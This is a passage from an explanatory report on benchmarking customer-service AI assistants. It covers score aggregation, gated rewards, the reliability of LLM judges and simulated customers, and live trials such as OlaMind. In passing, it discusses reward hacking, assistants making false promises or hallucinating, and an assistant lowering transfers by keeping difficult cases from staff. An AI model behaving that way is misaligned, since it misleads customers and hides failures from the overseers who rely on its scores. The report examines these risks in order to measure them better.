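A tester who doesn't want to defend a set of weights might weight every measure equally. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, did this in OlaBench, which they built from customer-service data at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A revised version appeared in 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

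OlaBench has three sets of conversations. The main set has 3,000 conversations, which an LLM judge grades from 1 to 5 for dialogue quality, compliance with policy and use of tools. The second set has 1,000 conversations and tests for critical business risks, such as admitting that the company is liable or promising too much. The third set also has 1,000 and tests for hallucinations, including invented facts and misuse of information the assistant has looked up.

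To put the five results on one scale, Gao and colleagues divide each grade by 5 and subtract each failure rate from 1. They then take the average and multiply it by 100. With Q, P and U for the three grades, B for the rate of business risks and H for the hallucination rate, the formula is

total = 100 × (Q/5 + P/5 + U/5 + (1 − B) + (1 − H)) / 5.

GPT-5.2's total works out like this:

| Measure | Result | On the common scale |
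|---|---|---|
| Dialogue quality | 3.61 | 0.722 |
| Policy compliance | 3.62 | 0.724 |
| Use of tools | 3.27 | 0.654 |
| Critical business risk | 40.6% | 0.594 |
| Hallucination | 16.5% | 0.835 |
| Average | | 0.7058 |

The model's total score is 70.58, even though it failed the risk test in 40.6% of conversations. Each measure contributes at most 20 points, so these failures lowered the total by only 8.12 points. The test conversations were chosen for these dangers, so the failure rate in ordinary service would probably be much lower. But a company that looked only at the total would not know it had a problem to investigate.

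Equal weights also favor some measures and demands over others. The worst possible grade, 1, still counts as 0.2, so the three grades have a narrower range than the two failure rates. And the five measures don't match the three demands one for one. Promising a refund that the policy rules out could lower the scores for policy compliance, business risk and hallucination, while a cold tone would mainly lower dialogue quality. An airline that averaged these measures would therefore give tone much less than equal weight.

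Small differences in weight can decide the order of models with close scores. Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5.2 by 70.84 to 70.58 because it had fewer business risks, even though it hallucinated more often, in 20.1% of cases. If hallucination counted twice, GPT-5.2 would lead by 72.7 to 72.4.

The offsetting is larger for ByteDance's own models, which the researchers trained to do well on the qualities OlaBench measures. One intermediate version, OlaMind-Stage-1, hallucinated in 38.1% of cases, more than twice GPT-5.2's rate, but still scored 79.66 overall. Compared with GPT-5.2, the extra hallucinations lowered its total by 4.3 points, but its better grades added 8 points and its lower rate of business risks added another 5.4. The final OlaMind scored 83.64 with a hallucination rate of 19.7%, still higher than GPT-5.2's.

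OlaBench also reports how long each model took: 18.0 seconds for GPT-5.2, 28.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and 6.4 for the final OlaMind. The average leaves these times out, which is sensible because there is no obvious way to weigh a faster reply against an invented fact. A company can instead set a maximum waiting time and rule out any assistant that exceeds it.

The five results also come from different sets of conversations, so they can't show how many customers received a reply that was correct, well written and compliant.

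### A gate

A gate multiplies one score by another, so a reply that breaks a rule loses a share of its whole score. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, November 2026) describes using a gate to train a customer-support assistant that answers questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends.

The score in this case is a reward, the number that training tries to increase. Its first part measures how well the answer rests on evidence. Precision, p, reflects how far the records and documents that the assistant looked up support its claims. Coverage, c, reflects how fully the answer includes the facts that a human employee gave in the same conversation, counting only facts that the researchers could verify from sources open to the assistant. A small bonus, r, rewards the assistant for consulting the right documents.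 A judge then scores the answer's compliance with the programme's rules, g, from 0 to 1. The reward is

min(1, 2pc/(p + c) + r) × (0.4 + 0.6g).

If p is 0.9, c is 0.6 and r is 0, the first part is 0.72. An answer that follows every rule (g = 1) keeps all of it, one with a g of 0.5 keeps 70% (0.50), and one with a g of 0 still keeps 40% (0.29).

Compliance with the rules needs a separate score because a true statement can still break a rule. For example, when an invited friend asks about a bonus, the records may also show what the inviter will receive. The assistant could report that amount correctly and with full support from the records, but the rules forbid disclosing it to the friend.

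The gate still allows some offsetting. A perfectly supported answer that completely breaks the rules gets 0.4, while a compliant answer gets less if the first part of its score is below 0.4. The table shows the results as the researchers changed the reward. One judge flagged answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, and another decided whether the assistant had addressed what the customer needed.

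| Reward | Answers flagged | Need addressed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 26.7% | 60.2% |
| Gate added | 17.2% | 59.1% |
| Gate, with style and intent replacing coverage | 23.5% | 72.4% |
| Gate, with more emphasis on precision | 12.3% | 60.5% |
| Weighted list of violations replacing g | 8.1% | 70.5% |

Adding the gate cut the share of flagged answers by about a third. The judge counted broken rules as well as inaccuracies, so some of that drop must come from better compliance rather than better accuracy.

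The third row shows a direct test of giving credit for manner. The researchers replaced coverage with a blend of 70% for resembling the answers that human staff give and 30% for addressing the customer's request. The assistant then addressed more customers' needs, but the share of flagged answers rose from 17.2% to 23.5%. In a trial with real customers, the assistant trained this way closed 78.6% of conversations without human help, compared with 84.4% for the final version. The two versions also differed in other ways, so style may not have caused the gap.

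In the later reward, Stoianov and colleagues replaced g with a list of ten possible faults, drawn from quality assessors' comments on 674 answers. The list includes poor ways of giving customers bad news, so it covers part of how the assistant treats people. Each fault has a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, and the sum of the weights of an answer's faults, up to a maximum of 1, replaces 1 − g. Breaking a mandatory rule has a weight of 0.5, so an answer with only that fault keeps 70% of its reward. The minimum is still 40%.

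### The rules applied to the refund case

The four replies to the bereaved traveller show how the choice of scoring method affects the result. In the table, the weighted sum weights facts at 0.4, tone at 0.2 and rules at 0.4. The gate averages facts and tone, then multiplies the result by 0.4 + 0.6 × rules. The last column shows whether the reply achieves a joint pass, which requires a score of 1 for both facts and rules and at least 0.5 for tone.

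| Reply | Facts | Tone | Rules | Average | Weighted sum | Gate | Joint pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Fail |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.60 | Fail |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Fail |
| D | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | Pass |

D comes first under every method, which improves on the ranking by voters who had not seen the policy and put D third. B comes second under the average, the weighted sum and the gate. A and C tie under the average and the weighted sum, but A is ahead of C under the gate. The joint pass does not distinguish between A, B and C.

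A kind but false reply beats a true one with a missing notice here only because the gate applies to rules and not to facts. Stoianov and colleagues' later rewards multiply by precision as well. A similar formula for the refund case would be

facts × (0.3 + 0.7 × tone) × (0.4 + 0.6 × rules).

This gives A a score of 0, B 0.44, C 0.40 and D 0.86, so A drops to last place. An airline that uses a gate therefore has to decide which demands should act as multipliers.

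Whether A or B scores higher depends on the weights. B scores 1 point more than A on facts and 0.8 less on tone, so its total is higher as long as the weight for facts is more than 0.8 times the weight for tone. With weights of 0.25 for facts, 0.5 for tone and 0.25 for rules, A would score 0.75 and B 0.60. A company that put a lot of weight on a warm tone could therefore unintentionally choose the reply that misled the customer.

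If the airline needs a verdict rather than a ranking, the pass mark also matters. With the weights in the table, a false statement or a missing notice lowers the score by 0.4, so any pass mark above 0.6 excludes A and C. A pass mark of 0.9 also excludes B and accepts only D, the same result as the joint pass. A weighted sum can therefore work well for a single conversation if the pass mark is high enough.

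That protection disappears when a benchmark averages over conversations before it applies a pass mark. Suppose two assistants each handle 100 conversations. The first makes a factual error in ten, is cold in another ten and breaks a rule in ten more. The second fails on all three demands in the same ten conversations and makes no mistakes in the rest. If each failure scores 0 and each success scores 1, both assistants average 0.9 on facts, tone and rules, so any weighted sum gives them the same total. But the first handled 70 conversations without a failure and the second handled 90. To see the difference, a tester has to combine the scores within each conversation before averaging.

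### When offsetting is acceptable

A gain on one score can reasonably offset a loss on another when the same customer experiences both and might accept the exchange. D's complaint notice makes its condolences more awkward, but the traveller learns from it what she can do next and may well be glad of it. Similarly, a tester can let a clear explanation make up for a slightly stiff greeting, since both are part of how the assistant treats one person.

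Averaging scores is much harder to defend when the loss and the benefit fall on different people. In an average over many conversations, a warm reply to one traveller can cancel out a false promise to another. Air Canada could not have answered Moffatt's claim by showing that its chatbot was polite to other customers. Legal duties are poorly suited to averaging for the same reason, because the company owes the required notice to each customer it refuses, whatever its average score.

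The severity of a fault matters too. A company might accept an otherwise excellent assistant that sometimes asks for information in the wrong order, but it should be far less willing to accept one that sometimes discloses a stranger's booking. A score that only counts broken rules gives both faults the same weight, so a tester who lets strengths offset faults should first separate the faults that no strength can offset from those that are merely undesirable.

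How scores should be combined also depends on what the result is used for. During training, partial credit helps a model improve step by step. Stoianov and colleagues used GRPO, a method in which the model writes eight replies to the same conversation and learns from how each reply's reward compares with the group's average. If a group consisted only of replies A, B and C, a joint pass would give each a reward of 0. Every reward would equal the average, so the model would learn nothing from that group. The gate in the table would give rewards of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, which average 0.50, so training would encourage B and discourage C.

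The same researchers also set a separate limit for launch, which high scores for style or coverage could not offset. The chatbot could launch only if human assessors found critical errors in fewer than 5% of the stretches of conversation they reviewed. They found such errors in 0.7% of 722 stretches. Because the limit applied to the overall rate, it allowed a few serious failures, as any realistic standard for a large service probably must.

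### What a joint pass loses

CXBench uses a joint pass, meaning that both the outcome and the process must pass. *InclusionMed* includes two healthcare benchmarks that also use a joint pass. PhysicianBench has 670 checkpoints across 100 cases, and a model completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. CHI-Bench, which covers healthcare administration, requires a run to pass both a program's checks and a rubric.

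A joint pass for the three demands can be written as

pass = facts × rules × t,

where t is 1 if the tone score reaches a chosen minimum and 0 if it does not. Nothing can offset a zero, which is the main attraction, but the verdict also throws away a lot of information.

Like any single grade, a joint pass doesn't show which demand failed. It also doesn't show how bad the failure was, because A, B and C all get 0, and so does a reply that is false, rude and unlawful. If an airline improved its assistant's replies from that level to B's, its customers would get correct information, but the pass rate wouldn't change. If every available assistant fails most conversations, a joint pass may not separate the promising ones from the hopeless ones.

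As with CXBench's checklists, the pass rate falls as the tester divides the demands into more requirements. Graders' mistakes also add up. If three independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of good replies, requiring a reply to pass all three will wrongly fail about 14% of them.

Finally, a joint pass needs a minimum score for tone, and there is no natural place to set it. Facts and rules are fairly easy to treat as met or not met, but tone varies by degree. With a minimum of 0.5, a tone score of 0.49 fails, while 0.51 counts the same as a perfect score.

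A company can recover most of this information by keeping the separate scores and using them in order. It could first remove every assistant whose rate of false statements or serious rule violations is above a fixed limit. It could then compare the rest by their joint pass rates, using the average tone score to choose between assistants with similar rates. It could still use the separate results to see what to fix. Under this procedure, neither GLM-4.7 nor MiniMax-M2.1 could be selected for its chat score unless it first met the limits on accuracy and procedure.

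The airline would still have to choose the minimum score for tone, preferably after asking customers which replies they found acceptable. If the minimum is 0.5, only D passes. If it is 0.9, none pass, and the airline would have to find a kinder way to word the complaint notice, because leaving it out would make D the same as C, which fails at either minimum.

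## How far the judges, simulated customers and scores can be trusted

A minimum score for tone protects customers only if the tone scores are accurate. In most of the tests described so far, one language model played the customer and another graded the conversation. LLM judges' ratings usually match human ratings on facts and rules, but the evidence on reassurance is mixed. Simulated customers look realistic to human reviewers, yet swapping one for another can change which assistant scores higher. Very few studies have checked whether high-scoring assistants serve real customers better.

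### Agreement with people, demand by demand

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study at the British bank NatWest, compares an LLM judge with people on several qualities at once. It describes an assistant that questions customers who report a suspicious payment and classifies each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. The bank's specialists held test conversations with the assistant and answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the assistant had shown empathy or might frustrate a customer. The judge, GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

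The judge agreed with people 79% to 92% of the time on compliance, factual accuracy, relevance and the closing summary, according to the paper's results (76% to 92% in its conclusion). It agreed with them about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration.

The 60% agreement between the specialists and the judge may be no better than chance. If each independently answered yes for 70% of the conversations, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. The higher figures need the same caution, because two unrelated graders who each answer yes 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases. Atreya and colleagues do not report how many conversations they compared or how often each grader answered yes to each question. They suggest that a bank may need people to check emotionally sensitive cases.

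Judges do well when they have a reference answer. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from real support tickets for cloud computing. Its judge decides whether a reply contains the key information in the reference answer, and it matched experts on 129 of 141 replies. Switching the judge to other models changed its accuracy by no more than three points.

The table compares these results with those for three benchmarks from earlier sections. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and the people ranked the replies in the same order.

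| Demand | Test | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | CirrusBench | Whether the key information was present | 91.5% of 141 replies |
| Facts | OlaBench | Whether the reply contained a hallucination | 82.6% of 5,000 cases |
| Rules | CXBench | Whether the run met every requirement | 88.3% of 120 runs |
| Rules | OlaBench | Policy compliance, from 1 to 5 | Rank correlation of 0.89 on 200 cases |
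| Reassurance | NatWest | Empathy and frustration, yes or no | About 60% |
| Reassurance | OlaBench | Dialogue quality, from 1 to 5 | Rank correlation of 0.87 on 200 cases |
| Reassurance | ServiceBench | Respect, from 1 to 5 | Rank correlation of 0.83 on 200 conversations |

The results for reassurance seem to conflict. OlaBench's result is easier to explain because its dialogue-quality score also covers understanding the request and keeping the conversation flowing, so a judge could match people's scores without being good at recognising empathy.

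ServiceBench's result is harder to set aside. Ng and colleagues had three people score the same 200 conversations. The average rank correlation between pairs of people was 0.81 for respect, 0.83 for process and 0.77 for remedy. GPT-5's correlations with the combined human scores were 0.83, 0.81 and 0.79, so it agreed with the group about as well as its members agreed with each other. (Matching a combined score is a little easier, because combining scores smooths out individual quirks.)

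The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap between the two studies. ServiceBench defines respect through things a reader can point to, such as stock phrases and repeated questions, while a yes-or-no question about empathy leaves more to each grader's judgment. Another difference is that ServiceBench's annotators read finished conversations, as the judge did, while NatWest's specialists had taken part in theirs. The specialists therefore knew whether a reply was irritating, which a reader has to guess. Reassurance depends on the customer's reaction, so NatWest's cruder comparison may be closer to what a company needs to know.

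OlaBench's judge was 82.6% accurate on hallucinations, but this single figure does not show how often it was wrong about good replies and how often about bad ones. The two error rates cannot be equal. If the judge got 17.4% of each wrong, a model that never hallucinated would have a measured hallucination rate of 17.4%, and any real hallucinations would raise that rate, yet GPT-5.2's measured rate was 16.5%. A company therefore needs to know separately how often the judge flags good replies and how often it misses bad ones.

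### The errors of CXBench's judge

Yu and colleagues published both kinds of error for CXBench, where 80% of the runs with a correct outcome were false passes. An expert reviewed 120 runs by GPT-5.4-mini that the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also graded.

| | Judge passed the run | Judge failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert passed the run** | 23 | 4 |
| **Expert failed the run** | 10 | 83 |

The judge and the expert agreed on 88.33% of the runs, only about 11 percentage points more than the 77.5% that a judge would have reached by failing every run. The judge was reliable when it failed a run, since the expert agreed with 83 of those 87 verdicts (95.4%), but not when it passed one, since the expert agreed with only 23 of 33 (69.7%).

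The judge's mistakes probably did not inflate the headline result, because they were more often lenient than harsh. Of the 466 false-passes, 329 depended on the judge alone. If 4.6% of those verdicts were wrong, about 15 runs were really compliant. If 30.3% of the 116 full successes were also wrong, about 35 of them were really false-passes. By this rough calculation, the number of false-passes would rise to 486, or 84% of the runs with a correct outcome.

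This estimate uses error rates from one assistant's runs, which the researchers had also used to refine the judge. The fixed rules had already removed some bad runs from the 116 successes, so the true correction may be smaller.

Yu and colleagues also regraded 720 runs with GPT-6 Astra. Its final verdicts matched the original judge's in 92% of cases, and the overall success rate moved only from 13.9% to 14.7%. But GLM-5.1's rate rose from 21.7% to 28.3% while GPT-5.4's slipped from 20.8% to 20.0%, which widened GLM-5.1's lead from 0.9 to 8.3 percentage points. The large gap between outcomes and procedure is therefore much better supported than the order of models with similar scores. Both judges came from OpenAI, so they may share some errors.

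### Strict and lenient judges

Judges can rank assistants in nearly the same order but differ on which ones pass. Ng and colleagues had four models grade the same ServiceBench conversations. All four ranked GPT-5 first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro second and Qwen3-32B third. Yet Qwen3-32B's average score was 3.14 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 3.53 with GPT-5, 4.22 with Llama 3.3 70B and 4.25 with Qwen3-32B itself. If the pass mark were 4, only the last two judges would pass it.

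Research on essay marking has found even larger differences in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays, giving each a mark out of 1,000. The models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. Replacing a model with a newer one changed the strictness of the scoring in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points. Averaging several scores for the same essay made the results steadier but no more accurate.

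Scores for single replies can also be unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when LLM judges scored each reply ten times without a reference answer, the scores varied between runs and clustered in a narrow, high range. When most replies score about the same, a small random change can move one from above the pass mark to below it.

Both kinds of problem can be partly fixed. In Sunkavalli's study, using human scores for 30 to 100 essays to adjust the judge's scores removed most of the error that such an adjustment can remove. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after each update to the judge caught four of the five changes in strictness. An airline could do something similar with conversations that customers have graded for tone, and reset its minimum score whenever it changes the judge.

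### Length and related models

ServiceBench's judge did not give long replies higher scores, although such replies tend to win votes in chatbot arenas. After allowing for differences between assistants and between complaints, Ng and colleagues found that when the assistant wrote twice as many words over a conversation, it scored about 0.4 points lower for respect, assuming the analysis used natural logarithms. The drop was smaller for process and almost zero for remedy. Long conversations may score badly because they often return to the same points without making progress.

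A bias that did appear was self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour models from its own family. To measure it, Ng and colleagues first standardised each judge's scores by subtracting the judge's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes differences in strictness. For conversation i and judge j, the advantage is

d_ij = z_ij − (average of the other three judges' standardised scores for conversation i),

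where z_ij is judge j's own standardised score. They then averaged d over all the conversations by one assistant.

| Judge | Advantage for its own family, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 0.09 |

Each judge was most biased toward models from its own family. GPT-5, the benchmark's main judge, had the weakest bias. Its lead over DeepSeek's model did not depend on that bias, since the DeepSeek judge also ranked GPT-5 higher.

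The same concern applies to PersonaChatBench, where Deng and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna for most of the grading. OpenAI's models took six of the top seven places for meeting users' needs across all six fields. They may be good at this, but using an OpenAI model as the judge makes it harder to be sure. In customer service, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came first with 79.44 and GPT-6 Luna scored only 68.77, so self-preference did not decide the result there. A company can reduce the risk by using a judge from a model family it is not testing.

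### One impression behind several scores

Scoring facts, tone and rules separately helps only if the judge considers them separately. Psychologists have documented the halo effect, in which a general impression influences a rater's scores for particular qualities, since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. This effect would let strength in one area offset weakness in another, even when a reply must pass on all three. The kind condolences in reply A, for example, might raise its score for facts.

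SAGE's results raise this possibility. Shi and colleagues compared each of SAGE's five chat scores with the overall chat score across 27 models. In every case R² was above 0.9, meaning that a straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation. They read this as a sign that the scores are consistent and that each contributes reliably to the total. They argue that an irregular pattern might have pointed to faulty rubrics or judges.

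But the overall score contains the five scores, so some correlation is guaranteed. Suppose the five have equal weights and equal spread, and every pair has the same correlation, r. Then the R² between any one of them and the total is

R² = (1 + 4r) / 5.

With equal weights, each of five unrelated scores would still have an R² of 0.2 with their average. For that R² to reach 0.9, the correlation between each pair of scores (r) has to be 0.875. SAGE's weights are not all equal, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that the five scores largely duplicate each other.

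The correlations between model averages could reflect a halo effect, or better models could simply be better at everything. The 27 models range from very small to very large, and the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, produced output in the wrong format 44% of the time, which could have lowered all its scores together. The judges did make some distinctions, giving Doubao-Seed-1.8 high marks for language and low marks for following instructions, relative to its overall score. The correlations can't show which explanation is right, because a halo effect happens when a judge scores an individual reply.

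Sunkavalli's essay study comes closer to isolating the effect. It used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each judge's strictness, then checked whether the remaining variation in a judge's scores for different traits still rose and fell together. When a judge gave all its scores in one response, the scores reflected a common impression. Asking for each score separately halved the effect.

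A comparison using the same scoring scheme for LLM judges and trained human markers found no convincing evidence that the effect was stronger in the LLM judges. An earlier, less fair comparison had suggested that it was at least as strong in them. Replacing LLM judges with people therefore might not remove the effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a grading program that, because of this effect, judges one criterion at a time by default.

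A company could use the refund replies to test for a halo effect. B and D differ only in tone, so if the judge gives B a lower score for facts, B's coldness has affected that score. C states the same facts as D but omits the notice, so a lower facts score for C would suggest that the omission had affected it. A few dozen pairs like these, each with one deliberate difference, would show which scores the company can treat as separate.

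### Simulated and real customers

NatWest's study also suggests how much results with simulated customers can differ from results with people. Atreya and colleagues built "digital twins" of customers from telephone transcripts, customer details and transaction records. In about 3,000 cases with these simulated customers, the assistant classified customers' problems 20.0% to 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old system, depending on the model. When specialists played the customers, the improvement was 16.0%.

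The paper does not state which model the specialists used or whether their cases matched the simulated ones, so other differences may explain the gap. But a simulated customer may well be easier to classify, because a twin based on a completed call has a full account of what happened, while a real caller may not yet know whether a payment was a scam.

Most checks of simulated customers test whether they follow their instructions. In PersonaChatBench, 95.7% of conversations passed an automated audit, averaged across 20 assistants and five of the six fields. The audit, done mostly by a language model, checked whether the simulated user kept to the persona and the facts, responded to what the assistant wrote, and avoided revealing hidden information. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that passing the audit does not show that the simulated users behave like people. Their main results also include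 the conversations that failed it.

ServiceBench had people with at least two years' experience in service industries review 200 conversations. They rated the conversations' realism at an average of 4.12 out of 5. They gave 4 or 5 to 99.0% of the conversations for keeping to the customer's persona, and to 88.5% for responding to what the assistant had written. This is better evidence, but realistic customers may not be representative. Each conversation could be believable even if the simulated customers accepted refunds far more readily than real ones do.

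Changing the model that played the customer affected the ranking. With GPT-5 as the customer, Qwen3-32B came third of seven assistants and Gemini 2.5 Flash came fifth. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the customer, they swapped places:

| Assistant | GPT-5 as customer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.09 | 2.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.73 | 3.23 |

Qwen3-32B's drop of 0.31 is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation of its score over five repeated runs was only 0.06. Ng and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent, which is fair for the top two assistants, since they kept their places. But a company choosing between the others should use more than one simulated customer.

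A simulated customer's persona can affect scores as much as the model that plays the customer. On the same 132 customer-service tasks in PersonaChatBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.70% of conversations with self-doubting customers but only 71.97% with customers who asked for reasons. A company's average score therefore depends on how many customers of each type it includes in its test, and Deng and colleagues did not measure how common these types are among real customers.

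Direct comparisons of simulated users with real ones are rarer. Deng and colleagues cite SimulatorArena, a 2025 benchmark that examines how well simulated users can stand in for people, but its tasks are maths tutoring and document creation, which are unlike a bereaved traveller's request for a refund.

CirrusBench replays real customers' messages instead of simulating customers. When the assistant's reply departs from the recorded answer, a checker decides whether the customer's next message would still make sense, and the test stops if it would not. This keeps the messiness of real requests, including text from screenshots, but the customer cannot react to anything new. The benchmark also uses only tickets that staff resolved, and just 70 of its 3,307 reference replies were meant mainly to calm the customer. It is therefore much better suited to testing accuracy than reassurance.

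### A trial with real customers

The best evidence linking a benchmark to customer outcomes comes from OlaMind, the assistant that Gao and colleagues trained alongside OlaBench. The training had four main steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 extracted the reasoning and service strategies behind conversations by highly rated human staff.
2. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples that used these strategies, which produced the Cold-Start version.
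3. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good replies, then rewarded dialogue quality, compliance, use of tools and performance on a rubric written for each case. At this stage there was no penalty for hallucinations or business risks.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the best of the resulting replies. A final round of reinforcement learning added penalties for hallucinations, risks and excessive length.

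Live trials tested the Cold-Start and final versions of OlaMind on 65% of the traffic in two settings, community support and livestreaming. Half the users, chosen at random, got OlaMind and the other half got the existing assistant.

| Setting | Version | Sessions that users marked resolved | Transfers to staff | Number of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community support | Cold-Start | +11.79% | −2.55% | 5,000 |
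| Community support | Final | +28.92% | −6.08% | 14,100 |
| Livestreaming | Cold-Start | +8.10% | −1.88% | 17,600 |
| Livestreaming | Final | +18.42% | −7.12% | 8,800 |

With the final version of OlaMind, resolution rose by an average of 23.67% and transfers fell by 6.6%. Random assignment makes this a strong test of whether OlaMind changed what users did, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Their size is less clear, because the paper does not give starting rates or specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If users had marked 50% of sessions resolved before, a 23.67% rise could mean an increase to about 62% or 74%, respectively.

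The Cold-Start results show a weakness in counting resolved sessions. With each of the three base models used to build OlaMind, the Cold-Start version hallucinated more often on OlaBench than the untrained model. With the strongest base model, the rate rose from 23.7% to 43.9%. Even so, more users marked their sessions resolved with the Cold-Start version than with the existing assistant. The existing assistant's hallucination rate is unpublished, so it may have been even less accurate. But users often cannot tell when an answer is false, and Moffatt might well have marked his Air Canada conversation as resolved on the day.

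A lower transfer rate is also an ambiguous sign, because an assistant can lower it by wrongly keeping difficult cases from staff. After launch, people checked a sample of conversations every day and found hallucinations in fewer than 10% of them and critical business risks in fewer than 0.05%. OlaBench's rates are much higher, at 19.7% and 8.7%, as expected for a benchmark that deliberately selects risky cases.

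### The same model as judge and contestant

OlaMind's benchmark score is harder to interpret than its live results. A commercial model, called Proprietary Model-B in the paper, graded three of the five measures that make up OlaBench's overall score, and the highest-scoring version of OlaMind is a trained version of that same model. The rewards used to train OlaMind also follow the benchmark's criteria.

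Gao and colleagues reply that they checked the judges against extensive human annotation to rule out circularity and reward hacking, which means earning high rewards without doing the job well. The judge's scores generally matched people's, but the paper does not break down the results by model, so the comparison cannot show whether the judge scored models related to it more leniently.

The scores are better evidence that the judge did not simply favour its own replies. Before training, Model-B scored only 3.28 out of 5 for dialogue quality, against GPT-5.2's 3.61. Versions of OlaMind built on two small Qwen models also beat GPT-5.2 overall, with 76.14 and 78.72 against 70.58. Training towards the benchmark's criteria more likely explains most of OlaMind's lead. Such training is reasonable if the criteria reflect what customers need, but it makes the comparison with GPT-5.2, which did not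 have it, less informative.

The final version of OlaMind did better than Cold-Start both on the benchmark and in the live trials, which do not depend on the judge. With the strongest base model, the final version scored 83.64 on the benchmark and Cold-Start scored 71.08. The final version also had larger gains in both live settings. This is encouraging, but two versions from one developer are weak evidence that a higher score generally means better service.

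A second comparison comes from Stoianov and colleagues' referral-programme assistant. Of the five reward designs, the one that rewarded resembling human staff scored highest offline for addressing customers' needs. With real customers, however, that version closed fewer conversations without human help than the final version did. A company choosing by the needs score alone could therefore have picked the version that performed worse with real customers.

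None of these live measures would reliably catch a false promise that the customer believed. A company could look for such promises by counting, some weeks later, how many customers had complained, contacted it again or had a claim refused. If conversations that passed all three checks led to fewer of these problems than the rest, the company would have direct evidence that its scores predict how customers fare.
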